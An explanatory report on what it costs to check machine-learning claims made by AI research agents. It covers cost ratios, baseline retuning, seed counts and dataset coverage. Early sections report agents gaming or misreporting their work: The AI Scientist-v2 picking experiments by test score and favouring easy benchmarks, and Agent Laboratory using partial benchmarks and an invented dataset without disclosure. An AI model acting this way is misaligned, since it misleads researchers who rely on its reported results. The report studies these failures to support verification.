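# The compute cost of checking machine-learning claims made by AI agents, and auditing them by sample

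## What has to be paid for when a machine-learning result is checked

Checking a machine-learning result means finding out, independently of whoever produced it, whether it holds. Most results come from experiments in which a researcher trains a model on data, measures how well it performs and compares its score with another model's. AI research agents, which are language models connected to tools for writing and running code, can now plan and run such experiments and write the paper, for anything from a few dollars to about a thousand dollars a paper. Anyone who wants to rely on the paper faces the further cost of checking it. Comparing the numbers in a table with those in a log costs next to nothing, but properly repeating the comparison between models can cost several times as much as the original work.

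### What a claim contains, and how an agent arrives at one

A claim is one checkable statement, such as "method A beats baseline B by 2 points on dataset D". The method is the new technique, and the baseline is the older one it is compared with. Points are units of a metric, such as the percentage of test questions a model answers correctly. Both techniques have hyperparameters, which are settings the researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate. The tuning budget is the number of settings the researcher tries before reporting the best score. The starting weights (the numbers the model adjusts as it learns) and the order of the data are usually random, and a number called the seed determines both. Changing the seed changes the score somewhat, so a 2-point lead can be due to luck.

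An agent usually reaches its claim after many attempts. The AI Scientist-v2, a system that carries a project from idea to finished manuscript, searches through a tree of experiments in which each node is one attempt. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), a language model picks the best node of the first stage, and the second stage branches out from it with other hyperparameters. A later stage removes parts of the method to see whether they matter and repeats experiments with new seeds. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) gives a budget of 21 nodes for the first stage and 12 for each of the other three, a total of 57 attempts for one paper, with up to an hour of running time per node. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), the researchers gave the same system at least 250 nodes before it wrote its final paper.

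A reader sees little of this search, and the reported score will tend to be too high if the system picks its winner partly by its score on the test set, the data that a researcher should hold back for one final measurement. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave The AI Scientist-v2 sets of five candidate experiments, ranked by their results. They then reversed the test scores and left the training and validation scores alone. Before the reversal, the system chose the top-ranked candidate in 82% of 200 trials and never chose the bottom one. Afterwards, it chose the top candidate in 31.5% of trials and the bottom one in 49%.

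### Eight depths of checking

The table lists the possible checks in rough order of cost. The top three are first-pass checks, which require no retraining, and the rest are deep checks, which require new experiments.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Read the paper | Contradictions, missing baselines, conclusions that the tables do not support | Anything the author left out |
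| Trace each number to a log | Invented or miscopied numbers, unreported runs, undisclosed changes to the data | Whether the logged run would come out the same way again |
| Re-run the evaluation on saved weights | Scoring errors, dependence on the evaluation settings | Whether training produces such weights again |
| Retrain once | Whether the code yields roughly the reported score | How much of the score is luck |
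| Retrain with new seeds | The spread of scores due to chance | Whether the baseline was any good: a badly tuned one can lose under every seed |
| Retune the baseline | Whether the lead comes from unequal tuning | Whether the lead exists on other data |
| Add datasets | How far the claim reaches | Whether the written description is complete |
| Rebuild the method from the text alone | Steps missing from the paper, dependence on quirks of the original code | Who made the mistake, if the rebuilt version fails |

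Reading the paper alone is a weak check on agent-written research. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for four kinds of fault, including selection by test score and leakage of test data into training, in balanced sets of 200 projects for each kind. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, though it still missed about a fifth of the faults and raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. The researchers planted some of the faults, so the rates may differ for faults that arise naturally. Some did arise naturally. Agent Laboratory, another research agent, evaluated its method on only part of the benchmark in one run and made up a synthetic dataset in another, and it disclosed neither in the resulting papers.

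A checker cannot tell from logs which evaluation was the right one. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reproduced a result for LeWorldModel, a model that learns how an environment responds to actions and uses this to plan. The original paper reports that it reaches about 87% of its goals in TwoRoom, a simple task in which a point moves between two rooms through a door. Singh evaluated the original authors' saved weights under two published protocols. The settings in the code repository gave 84%, while those in the paper's appendix, with goals further away and more steps allowed, gave 14%. A batch of fifty test episodes took between fifteen minutes and an hour on a laptop, so it took very little compute to find that the headline number depends on settings that differ between the paper and the code.

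Evaluation is sometimes expensive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that running SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, had come to cost thousands of dollars for some models. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites an audit of one benchmark that used roughly 500 to 650 hours on H100 graphics processors (GPUs) for evaluation and about 84 for training. In such cases, the item in the third row of the table costs more than the item in the fourth.

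Singh's own retraining shows that a result from one trained model settles little. Each run cost about six dollars. The best model reached 94% of its goals, against 84% for the original weights on the same fifty episodes, but the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.0625), and every figure comes from a single seed. Singh had also measured an effect of 39.1 points under a plan fixed in advance, but on another trained model it became a deficit of 6.4 points.

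Running more seeds does not test whether a result depends on the choice of dataset, and agents do not choose datasets neutrally. Luo and colleagues offered The AI Scientist-v2 twenty benchmarks in five tiers of difficulty. When the list included the best known score on each benchmark, 47% of the system's choices fell in the easiest tier, compared with 18% when the scores were left out. A method's lead on benchmarks chosen this way may disappear on harder ones.

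Rebuilding a method can reveal details that rerunning the original script would reproduce without anyone noticing. Singh wrote a new implementation using both the paper and the released code, which is easier than working from text alone, and still found four important conventions that appeared in no configuration file, including how the program grouped actions before passing them to the model. Training stalled without these conventions, and adding them made the final error on held-out data 36 times lower. Rebuilding can also introduce mistakes. Singh had to discard the planning results of three training runs because the test environment was a simplified version that looked almost the same as the real one. The GPU time cost about $24 in total, and evaluation and diagnosis took several hundred hours of processor time on a laptop.

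*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which draws on work on agents that improve themselves, recommends running the cheapest checks first. In that work, a mechanical check cost almost nothing, grading by a language model took thousands of tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill), and a fresh evaluation took millions. The full accounts cover only one run, so these figures are orders of magnitude at best.

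### The cost ratio

Generation cost is everything spent to produce a claim, including model tokens, exploratory runs, failed runs and the final run. Verification cost is everything somebody else spends to decide whether the claim holds. The cost ratio, r, is verification cost divided by generation cost, and it means little unless the depth of the check is also stated.

Suppose one training run takes 1 unit of compute, and an agent made 12 exploratory runs and 1 final run. Ignoring tokens, generation used 13 units. Retraining once takes 1 unit, so r is 1/13, or about 0.08. A more serious check trains the method and the baseline with five seeds each, which takes 10 runs. It also tries 20 settings for the baseline, which takes another 20 runs, so the total is 30 units and r is about 2.3. Repeating this on three datasets takes 90 units, which raises r to about 7.

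If E is the number of exploratory runs, S the number of seeds, T the number of tuning trials for the baseline and D the number of datasets, then

r = D × (2S + T) / (E + 1).

E appears only in the denominator. The checker starts from the agent's final configuration and does not repeat the search, so a check can take much less compute than the work it examines. The same holds at the largest scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. Someone who already knew what worked could repeat the result for a fraction of the total.

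The number of runs needed for a check multiplies, because each new dataset needs its own full set of seeds and tuning trials. The checker also has to run experiments that the agent may never have made, such as twenty attempts to improve the baseline's score. The measured compute for retuning, and for seeds and datasets, varies a great deal from field to field.

The ratio also depends heavily on how long the agent searched. The next table repeats the example with the two search budgets of The AI Scientist-v2, counting every node as one full training run. This overstates the compute used in the search, since some nodes crash and others only repair a bug.

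| Check | Cost in units | r after 13 runs | r after 57 runs | r after 250 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rerun | 1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Five seeds for both arms | 10 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| The same, plus 20 baseline trials | 30 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| All of this on three datasets | 90 | 6.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

A low r is therefore not a sign of quality. The agent that made 250 attempts has a low r because those attempts used so much compute, and if it chose among them by test score, it also had more chances to pick a lucky one. Including token costs lowers r further. If tokens cost as much as the 13 runs together, every figure in the third column halves.

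### Whether AI has made checking relatively more expensive

Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* that AI has made papers much easier to produce but not comparably easier to check. A plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which kept out much unreliable material before any reviewer saw it. A checker still has to identify the claims, find the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions and decide whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The author organises the argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to repeat the checking. Ma doesn't expect better models alone to solve the problem, because people who profit from publication counts can go on using careless systems, and a stronger generator multiplies the number of papers while a verifier has to work through them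 one at a time.

The argument is convincing for reading and reviewing, which mostly take attention, but it applies less directly to deep checks. A training run takes about as much compute for a checker as for an author, and making papers easier to write does not change the 30 or 90 units in the example. But as the number of papers grows, so does the total compute needed to check them, so checking only a random sample is worth considering. Ma gives no measurements of the effort or compute involved and concedes that empirical reproduction needs separate treatment.

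Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, point out that an agent able to produce analyses at almost no cost can also attempt refutations at almost no cost. But they also show why more analysis may not be enough. They told one agent to find a link between vitamin D and depression in a public health survey and another to find none, and both succeeded with defensible methods. Settling the question would take new experiments, which are slow in biology. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes mathematics and computer science as fields often seen as exceptions, because validation there can run on a computer. Machine learning shares this advantage up to a point, since an agent can set up a rerun for very little money, but someone still has to pay for the GPU time.

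Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) set a much stricter standard in *From Fluent to Verifiable*. They call a research agent auditable only if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them (E_verify ≪ E_generate). The reviewers may use the agent's outputs, its cited sources and a provenance graph, a structured record linking each claim to its evidence through the steps of reasoning. A system fails if reviewers have to rerun experiments or reconstruct the reasoning from logs. Their motivating example is a paper by The AI Scientist that claimed better training efficiency although its method used 23% more computation and took 18% longer. Outside evaluators needed hours to work out what had happened, which Rasheed and colleagues say is about as long as doing the research by hand.

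The standard is sensible for an error of that kind, since the evidence against the claim already existed and a good record would have put it next to the claim. But Rasheed and colleagues measure audit effort in an expert's minutes per claim, not in compute, and don't say how much smaller it has to be. The single rerun in the example, which uses 8% of the resources needed for generation, might well satisfy the inequality but would still break the rule against re-execution. More seriously, an agent could fully meet the standard with a false claim. If it tried twelve settings for its own method and only one for the baseline, every number would trace correctly to a genuine log, but the lead might still vanish once somebody tuned the baseline. No provenance graph contains the tuned baseline's result, because nobody has run that experiment. The same is true of results from new seeds and further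 datasets.

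## Retuning the baselines: from image generators to language-model optimizers

A checker who suspects that a baseline was badly tuned has to retrain it with better settings. Machine-learning researchers have been doing this for years, one field at a time, in reality-check studies. These studies retest published methods under one protocol, with equally tuned baselines, repeated seeds and common datasets. The compute they need depends largely on how many settings the researchers try for each method.

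### How unequal tuning produces a false gain

Suppose a new method and its baseline are equally good. For either of them, a hyperparameter setting picked at random is equally likely to score anywhere between 70 and 80 points. A researcher who tries one setting can expect 75. A researcher who tries several and reports the best can expect more, because the best score stays below some value x only if every trial does. If one trial falls below x with probability F(x), all k trials fall below it with probability F(x)^k, which shrinks as k grows. With scores spread evenly from 70 to 80, the expected best score is

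70 + 10 × k / (k + 1).

The table compares a baseline that received k trials with a new method that received 20.

| Trials for the baseline (k) | Baseline's expected best score | Apparent lead of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 77.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 78.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 79.1 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 79.5 | 0 |
| 50 | 79.8 | −0.3 |

An author who tries 20 settings for the new method and three for the baseline can therefore expect to report a 2-point lead that doesn't exist. The curve flattens quickly, though. Raising the baseline from three trials to 20 removes the false lead, while another 30 trials add only 0.3 points. Real curves can flatten much later, especially when a method has many hyperparameters and only a few combinations work well.

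In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed replacing the single reported score with a curve showing the expected validation performance of the best model found, as a function of the number of search trials or total training time. A reader can then compare two methods at the same budget. The reader can also use the curve to estimate the compute needed to reach a given accuracy, which ranged from hours to weeks for the published results they examined.

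In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed that the estimator of the curve in *Show Your Work* is biased and tends to underestimate, and derived an unbiased one. Drawing trials with replacement can produce this kind of bias. For example, if three recorded trials scored 70, 75 and 80, we can estimate the expected best of two by averaging the higher score over possible draws. Drawing two different trials gives 75 for one of the three possible pairs and 80 for the other two, an average of 78.3. Drawing with replacement allows the same trial to come up twice, which lowers the average to 77.2.

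### Image generators and recommender systems

An early study of this type concerned generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Researchers had published many variants, most of which changed the quantity that training minimises. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven variants and a variational autoencoder, another kind of generator, on four image datasets. For each model and dataset, they tried 100 random settings from wide ranges and retrained the best one with 50 seeds. They also ran a smaller search of 50 settings from narrower ranges, which they had chosen on a single dataset. They scored the models by Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares statistical features of generated and real images and is lower for better models.

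Most variants reached similar scores once they had enough trials. To measure the effect of the budget, Lucic and colleagues repeatedly drew subsets of their 100 runs and recorded the best score in each. A variant that did worse at equal budgets could beat a better one if it received more trials, and at small budgets they could not statistically distinguish the variants. The ranking also changed with the data. WGAN-GP averaged 20.3 on handwritten digits, against 6.8 for the older non-saturating GAN, but on photographs of faces WGAN-GP averaged 30.0 and the older GAN 55.0.

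They concluded that no variant consistently outperformed the non-saturating GAN. This seems to slightly understate the performance of one variant, WGAN, which had a lower average than the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets. But the difference was negligible on handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was not much larger than the spread between seeds.

Reproducing the experiments takes about 6.85 years on one Nvidia P100, a GPU several generations older than the H100. That is roughly 60,000 GPU-hours, or 7,500 for each of the eight models.

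In recommender systems, the neglected baselines were very simple. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined neural recommendation methods. The group's longer study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), covered methods published at prestigious conferences between 2015 and 2018. The group could reproduce the results of 12 neural methods, and simple techniques, such as recommending whatever the most similar users liked, could outperform 11 of them. None of the complex neural methods was consistently better than existing learning-based techniques such as matrix factorization, which describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. Simple baselines like these usually take little compute to fit, so tuning them should add little to the compute needed to rerun the neural methods.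 *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) raised the same concern about metric learning, which trains models to place similar items close together.

### Eleven optimizers under one protocol

Training language models takes far more compute than training image generators. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors on a batch of data into changes to its weights, and the standard choice for language models has long been AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten newer optimizers claimed to train models 1.4 to 3 times as fast as AdamW, with most of the claims at 2 times. At the time, few developers of large models had adopted any of them.

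One hyperparameter, the learning rate, accounts for much of this. Several of the papers ran AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0006, taken from the published recipe for GPT-3. The slides by Wen and colleagues show that raising the rate to 0.008 makes AdamW about twice as fast on a model with 130 million parameters. A new optimizer that was only as fast as a properly tuned AdamW could therefore have appeared about twice as fast as the baseline.

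To find out what remained, Wen and colleagues tested eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained on one, two, four and eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. They tuned in three phases:

1. For six combinations of model size and data, they varied one hyperparameter at a time and held the others fixed. They kept a new value if it lowered the final loss, a measure of prediction error, by more than 0.003, and repeated the passes until nothing improved. For AdamW this covered the learning rate, batch size, weight decay (which pulls weights towards zero), warm-up (the steps over which the learning rate rises) and several others.
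2. They identified the hyperparameters whose best values shifted with scale and retuned only those for six larger combinations. AdamW had four such hyperparameters, while an optimizer called Muon had one.
3. They fitted formulas to the best values from the 12 combinations and used them to predict settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. As a test, they ran a full search for AdamW at that size, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

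They measured speed by the number of training tokens an optimizer needs to reach a given loss. If an optimizer needs 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speed-up is 1.3. They compared only finished runs, because the ranking of two optimizers can reverse as the learning rate falls towards the end of training.

| Optimizer | Earlier claim | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Soap | 1.4× | 1.2–1.3× at 300M and 520M parameters, about 1.1× at 1.2B |
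| Muon | 1.3× to 2× | About 1.3× on small models, about 1.1× at 1.2B |
| MARS | 2× | No more than about 1.1× |
| Cautious AdamW | 2× | No more than about 1.1× |
| Sophia | 2× | No significant gain below 0.5B |
| Block-wise Learning Rate Adam, FOCUS, SWAN, SPlus | 2× | Not run |
| DION | 3× | Not run |

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the retuned AdamW baseline. Soap came closest to its originally claimed speedup, and its inventors were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately.

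The evidence for the small models is strong, but the figure of 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters rests on very small differences. With the most data, AdamW finished at a loss of 2.752 and Muon at 2.748, based on one listed run each. That gap of 0.004 is barely larger than the 0.003 by which the predicted settings missed the optimum in the test. AdamW also had a slightly higher average on ten downstream benchmarks, 67.15 against 66.98. Wen and colleagues extrapolate that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Their published coefficients put that difference at about 0.002, which is less than the error of either fitted curve, so it doesn't show which optimizer would do better.

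The search was also limited because it changed one hyperparameter at a time, which can miss a good combination of two, and started from settings close to those in the original papers. Finding better settings could help either side, but is unlikely to bring back a twofold speed-up.

### The cost of the study and the cost per claim

Wen and colleagues used 128 of Google's TPU v5-lite chips, which they equate to about 12 H100s, but they don't total the compute, so the times below are estimates. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and I assume an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its peak.

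| Work | Runs | Estimated H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One run at 130M parameters, 1× data | 1 | 1.4 |
| Final AdamW search at 130M, 1× data | 19 | 27 |
| Final AdamW search at 1.2B, 1× data | 20 | 2,400 |
| One run at 1.2B, 8× data | 1 | 970 |
| Whole study | Several thousand | 35,000–60,000 |

The lower total assumes 20 settings per optimizer for each combination in the first phase and three in the second, plus the larger runs listed in the paper's appendices. The upper total assumes about 60 settings in the first phase, because the project's online report, *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, shows 61 runs beside its example AdamW search. On hardware equivalent to 12 H100s, either total would take between four and seven months of continuous running.

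This comes to between 3,500 and 6,000 H100-hours for each of the ten alternatives to AdamW, which would be far too much for a routine check of a paper that cost a thousand dollars to produce. But most of the compute went to measuring how the gains change with model size and data. Finding out that the usual AdamW baseline was badly tuned took much less. The final search at 130 million parameters used an estimated 27 H100-hours. It bears on at least five papers (those on Sophia, MARS, Cautious AdamW, Block-wise Learning Rate Adam and FOCUS) because they all used a similar baseline, so the search took about five H100-hours per paper.

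Wen and colleagues had tuned AdamW properly, so they could also assess claims without running the new method. They never trained a model with FOCUS, but they could see that its baseline resembled the weak one. They also noted that the report claiming a twofold speed-up for Muon had used an AdamW learning rate of 0.0008 to 0.0009. Such a comparison takes minutes and can show that a claimed gain is unsupported, but measuring how much of the gain is real still requires training with the new optimizer.

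### One tuned baseline for twenty claims

Checking several claims takes fewer runs when they share a baseline. Suppose that a check uses five seeds for each side and 20 tuning trials for the baseline, as in the earlier example of the cost ratio. Checking one claim takes 30 runs, so checking 20 claims separately takes 600. If all 20 compare a new method with the same baseline on the same task, the checker tunes and runs that baseline once, for 25 runs, and then needs only five for each new method. The total is 125 runs, or 6.25 per claim, which is 79% fewer. For a claim that took 13 runs to generate, the cost ratio falls from 2.3 to about 0.5.

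This assumes that the authors have already tuned their own methods well, which is usually safe because they want those methods to win. In a neutral comparison, the checker has to retune the new methods too, so sharing helps much less.

| Claims sharing the baseline | Runs per claim, new method as published | Runs per claim, new method retuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 |
| 20 | 6.25 | 26.25 |
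| 100 | 5.25 | 25.25 |

With retuning on both sides, sharing can never save more than half, because every new method still needs a search of its own.

A shared baseline also has to suit every claim it is used to check, and a change in model size alone can make it unsuitable. The best AdamW learning rate was 0.008 at 130 million parameters and 0.002 at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, a run at 0.008 ended with a loss of 7.35 instead of about 2.91. A checker who reused the small model's setting would have made almost any new optimizer look far better than AdamW. The formulas from the third phase avoid this problem by predicting a setting for each size, but fitting them took searches at 12 smaller combinations.

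Differences in the data can matter just as much. Sophia's inventors did tune AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not shuffle the training data completely, and a much lower rate worked best under those conditions. When Wen and colleagues shuffled the data fully, they could raise the rate, and most of Sophia's advantage disappeared. The best settings can also depend on the length of training. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), AdamW with a weight decay of 0.5 beat AdamW with the usual 0.1 at every training length except the longest.

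Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi also ranked MARS above Muon in that comparison, while Wen and colleagues found the opposite and attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov's team did its most thorough tuning with batches of up to 100,000 tokens, whereas Wen's team used batches of at least 400,000. MARS averages out noise in the updates, which helps more when batches are small. A checker can therefore get different answers about the same claim from two careful studies, even if both tuned AdamW well.

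The best baseline for one metric may not be the best for another. Wen and colleagues chose the settings that reach the lowest loss on a fixed amount of data, and they count tokens instead of hours. Muon and similar optimizers need up to about 10% more computation per step even when well implemented, which would cancel nearly all of a 1.1-fold saving in tokens. They add in their slides that larger batches use the hardware more efficiently, so someone who cares about training time might choose a different batch size for AdamW and would then have to retune AdamW. An auditor with 20 agent-written papers on 20 unrelated tasks could not share a baseline between them and would still need 30 runs per claim.

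## Repeating seeds and adding datasets: what a reliable comparison costs

Even a well-tuned baseline can lose by luck, so a checker also has to train both methods again with new seeds. The number of repeats needed depends on how large the claimed gain is relative to the spread in results between runs.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

Let s be the standard deviation of the scores (roughly, how far a typical run lies from the average), d the true difference between the two methods and n the number of seeds for each. The difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of s × √(2/n). By the usual convention, a checker accepts a difference as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when the methods are equally good. The checker also wants a good chance of noticing a real gain. For an 80% chance, known as 80% power, the true difference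 has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.80 in total. Setting d equal to 2.80 × s × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

n = 15.7 × (s / d)².

The table applies this to a standard deviation of 0.5 points. As in the earlier example, the check includes 20 tuning trials for the baseline, and the agent made 13 runs.

| Claimed gain | Seeds per method | Runs for the whole check | Cost ratio r |
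|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 | 28 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 points | 16 | 52 | 4.0 |
| 0.25 points | 63 | 146 | 11 |
| 0.1 points | 393 | 806 | 62 |

Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of seeds needed, so claims of small gains take by far the most compute to check. The five seeds assumed earlier are enough to detect a gain of about 1.8 standard deviations, or 0.9 points here.

The formula gives too low a number when n is very small. It treats s as known, but a checker with four seeds per method has to estimate s from the same eight runs. The appropriate t-test allows for this by raising the threshold from 1.96 to 2.45 standard errors, which cuts the power to about 65%. Five seeds per method bring the power close to 80%, and six bring it above 80%. When the formula gives 16 seeds, the error is almost gone, since the exact answer is 17. For a 2-point gain, the formula gives one seed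 per method, which would leave the checker unable to measure the spread.

Planning from a small pilot is also risky. A standard deviation estimated from four runs could well be half the true value. The formula squares the standard deviation, so the checker would then plan for only a quarter of the seeds needed.

### Which sources of randomness to vary

The starting weights are only one source of chance. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured several sources on five tasks, covering image classification, image segmentation, two language tasks and predicting how strongly short protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. They varied each source 200 times while holding the rest fixed. The choice of examples for the training and test sets produced the most variance. The starting weights generally produced less than half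 as much, about the same as the order of the data. They also repeated the hyperparameter search 20 times, with up to 200 trials in each search, which produced about as much variance on average as the starting weights. Together, these sources produced variation of the same order as the published improvements on such tasks.

An ideal check would therefore randomise everything and run a new hyperparameter search for each measurement. With k measurements and T trials per search, that takes about k × T training runs. Searching once and reusing the settings takes about k + T. If k and T are both 100, the ideal check needs 10,000 runs and the single-search check needs 200. Bouthillier and colleagues measured 1,070 hours for 100 ideal measurements and 21 hours for 100 single-search ones, a 51-fold reduction. The term 2S + T in the cost-ratio formula describes a single-search check.

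The two estimates are not equally precise, however. Runs that share one set of hyperparameters also share any bad luck in the search, so their scores are correlated. If V is the variance of a single run and ρ the average correlation between runs, the variance of the average of k runs is

V × (1/k + ρ × (k − 1)/k).

The variance of the average never falls below ρ × V, however many runs the checker adds. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 runs are only as precise as about nine independent ones. In the experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues, the lower-compute estimator levelled off at the precision of between two and 100 ideal measurements, depending on the task. Two ideal measurements take about 21 hours, so if running times were similar across tasks, this estimator saved no compute on the worst task. On the best task, it still used 51 times less compute. These results come from varying everything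 except the search. Varying only the starting weights, which was the common practice, never did better than two ideal measurements. A checker can therefore gain precision with no extra compute by also changing the data split and the order of the examples.

Pairing the runs also reduces the number of seeds needed. In each pair, the checker gives both methods the same data split and data order, then compares their scores. If the paired scores have a correlation of c, the required number of seeds is multiplied by 1 − c, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Sharing the seed for the starting weights doesn't help much if the two models have different architectures.

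Statistical significance alone is a weak standard, because with enough seeds even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend measuring how often the new method beats the baseline when each is run once, and suggest 75% as the threshold for a worthwhile gain. Detecting this takes 29 runs per method if the risks of a false positive and a false negative are each to be at most 5%. This is more than the 16 in the table mostly because it requires higher power. At 80% power, their formula gives 17.

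They also simulated comparing one run of each method, which takes much less compute. With a threshold typical of published improvements, this missed about 75% of the real gains and accepted about 10% of the false ones. Their criterion, with 50 runs, missed about 30% of the real gains and accepted about 5% of the false ones.

### Stopping once the answer is clear

A checker can save runs by adding seeds in batches and stopping once the result is clear. Suppose it tests after 4, 8, 12 and 16 seeds per method. A large gain will usually be obvious before the last batch. But each test is another chance of a false positive, so with four tests at the 5% level, the chance of accepting a method that is no better than the baseline rises to about 13%. An agent that keeps adding seeds until its method wins makes the same mistake, and a reader who sees only the final average can't tell that it did.

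The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of the four tests must meet a level of 1.25%. This is stricter than necessary because the later tests reuse the earlier data. Pocock's method, from clinical trials, allows about 1.8% at each of four tests. The O'Brien–Fleming method starts very strict and ends close to the usual 5%, which suits a checker who wants to stop early only when the evidence is overwhelming.

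With a standard deviation of 0.5 and a true gain of 1 point, a checker using a Bonferroni-corrected t-test would stop after four seeds about a third of the time and by eight seeds about 85% of the time. The checker would run about seven seeds per method on average, instead of the full 16. The correction is a bigger drawback when the gain is small, because the checker has to raise the maximum from 16 seeds to about 23 to keep 80% power for a half-point gain.

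The checker can also stop early if, for example, the baseline is ahead after eight seeds. Stopping for this reason can't increase the number of false gains accepted, though the checker will occasionally miss a real one. In either case, the checker has to write down the rule before seeing any results.

Testing several claims at once creates a similar problem. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest a correction such as Bonferroni's when a benchmark compares many methods, but warn that the correction becomes very demanding as the number of methods grows.

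### Gains in mathematical reasoning

Luck can also affect the evaluation of an already trained model. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using 20 seeds each. The seeds controlled the randomness in the models' answers, so the models didn't need retraining.

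The scores varied a lot because the tests were short. AIME 2024, an American school competition, has 30 questions, so each correct answer adds 3.3 points. The paper's text reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but none in its main results table exceeds 9, so the 15 may be the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for tests of this size, while several of the original papers used five or fewer.

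They then re-evaluated published models under one protocol, with decoding settings tuned for each model. Many were versions of R1-Distill, a small model trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1, that had been trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of scores over ten runs for the version with 1.5 billion parameters.

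| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Verdict of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | Starting point |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | No significant gain |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | No significant gain |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | Modest gain that did not carry over to 2025 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | Significant gain |

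The gains of 10 to 15% originally reported for the Open-RS models disappeared. DeepScaleR was the only model in this group with robust gains across the benchmarks. Reinforcement learning did better when it started from Qwen2.5 models without such distillation, although the results usually stayed below those of Qwen's own instruction-tuned versions. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked solutions, produced the most dependable gains.

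The verdict on STILL-3 seems a little harsh. Its 6-point lead on AIME 2024 would be significant in an ordinary t-test (p of about 0.02), but not after correcting for the study's six benchmarks, and its lead on AIME 2025 was only 1.7 points. The evidence for a real gain is therefore weak, but ten runs are too few to rule one out.

Scores can also change with the hardware and software used. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, one model's average on AIME 2024 changed by up to 8 points. A checker comparing two models therefore has to run both on the same setup, and can't safely compare a new score with a published one.

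Ten evaluation runs usually take much less compute than ten training runs, but they show only that this copy of DeepScaleR is better than this copy of R1-Distill, not that the training recipe would produce a similar gain again. Repeating the same 30 questions also doesn't show how the models compare on other questions. FastCuRL's lead, for example, fell from 7.6 points on the 2024 problems to 4.7 on those from 2025.

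### Sixteen datasets for one architecture

Testing a claim about an architecture often takes many datasets, and each may require separate training. *The Well* (Ohana, McCabe and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 16 datasets of physics simulations, from sound waves to exploding stars. Researchers use it to train surrogate models, which approximate a slow simulation with much less compute. To provide baselines, Ohana, McCabe and colleagues trained four architectures on each dataset for up to 12 hours on one H100. They tried five learning rates and reported the run that did best on validation data.

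A new architecture evaluated in the same way needs

5 learning rates × 16 datasets × 12 hours = 960 H100-hours.

The evaluation takes 960 H100-hours, 80 times the 12 hours needed for a single training run. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the price at about $2,400, assuming $2.50 per H100-hour, and at $9,600 for all four baselines. The ratio is lower if the agent did any exploring. If it did 13 runs of 12 hours each, the evaluation would take about 6 times as much compute as the agent used.

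The 960 hours don't include repeated seeds. Running the best setting with four more seeds on every dataset would add 768 hours, bringing the total to 1,728 hours for the new architecture alone.

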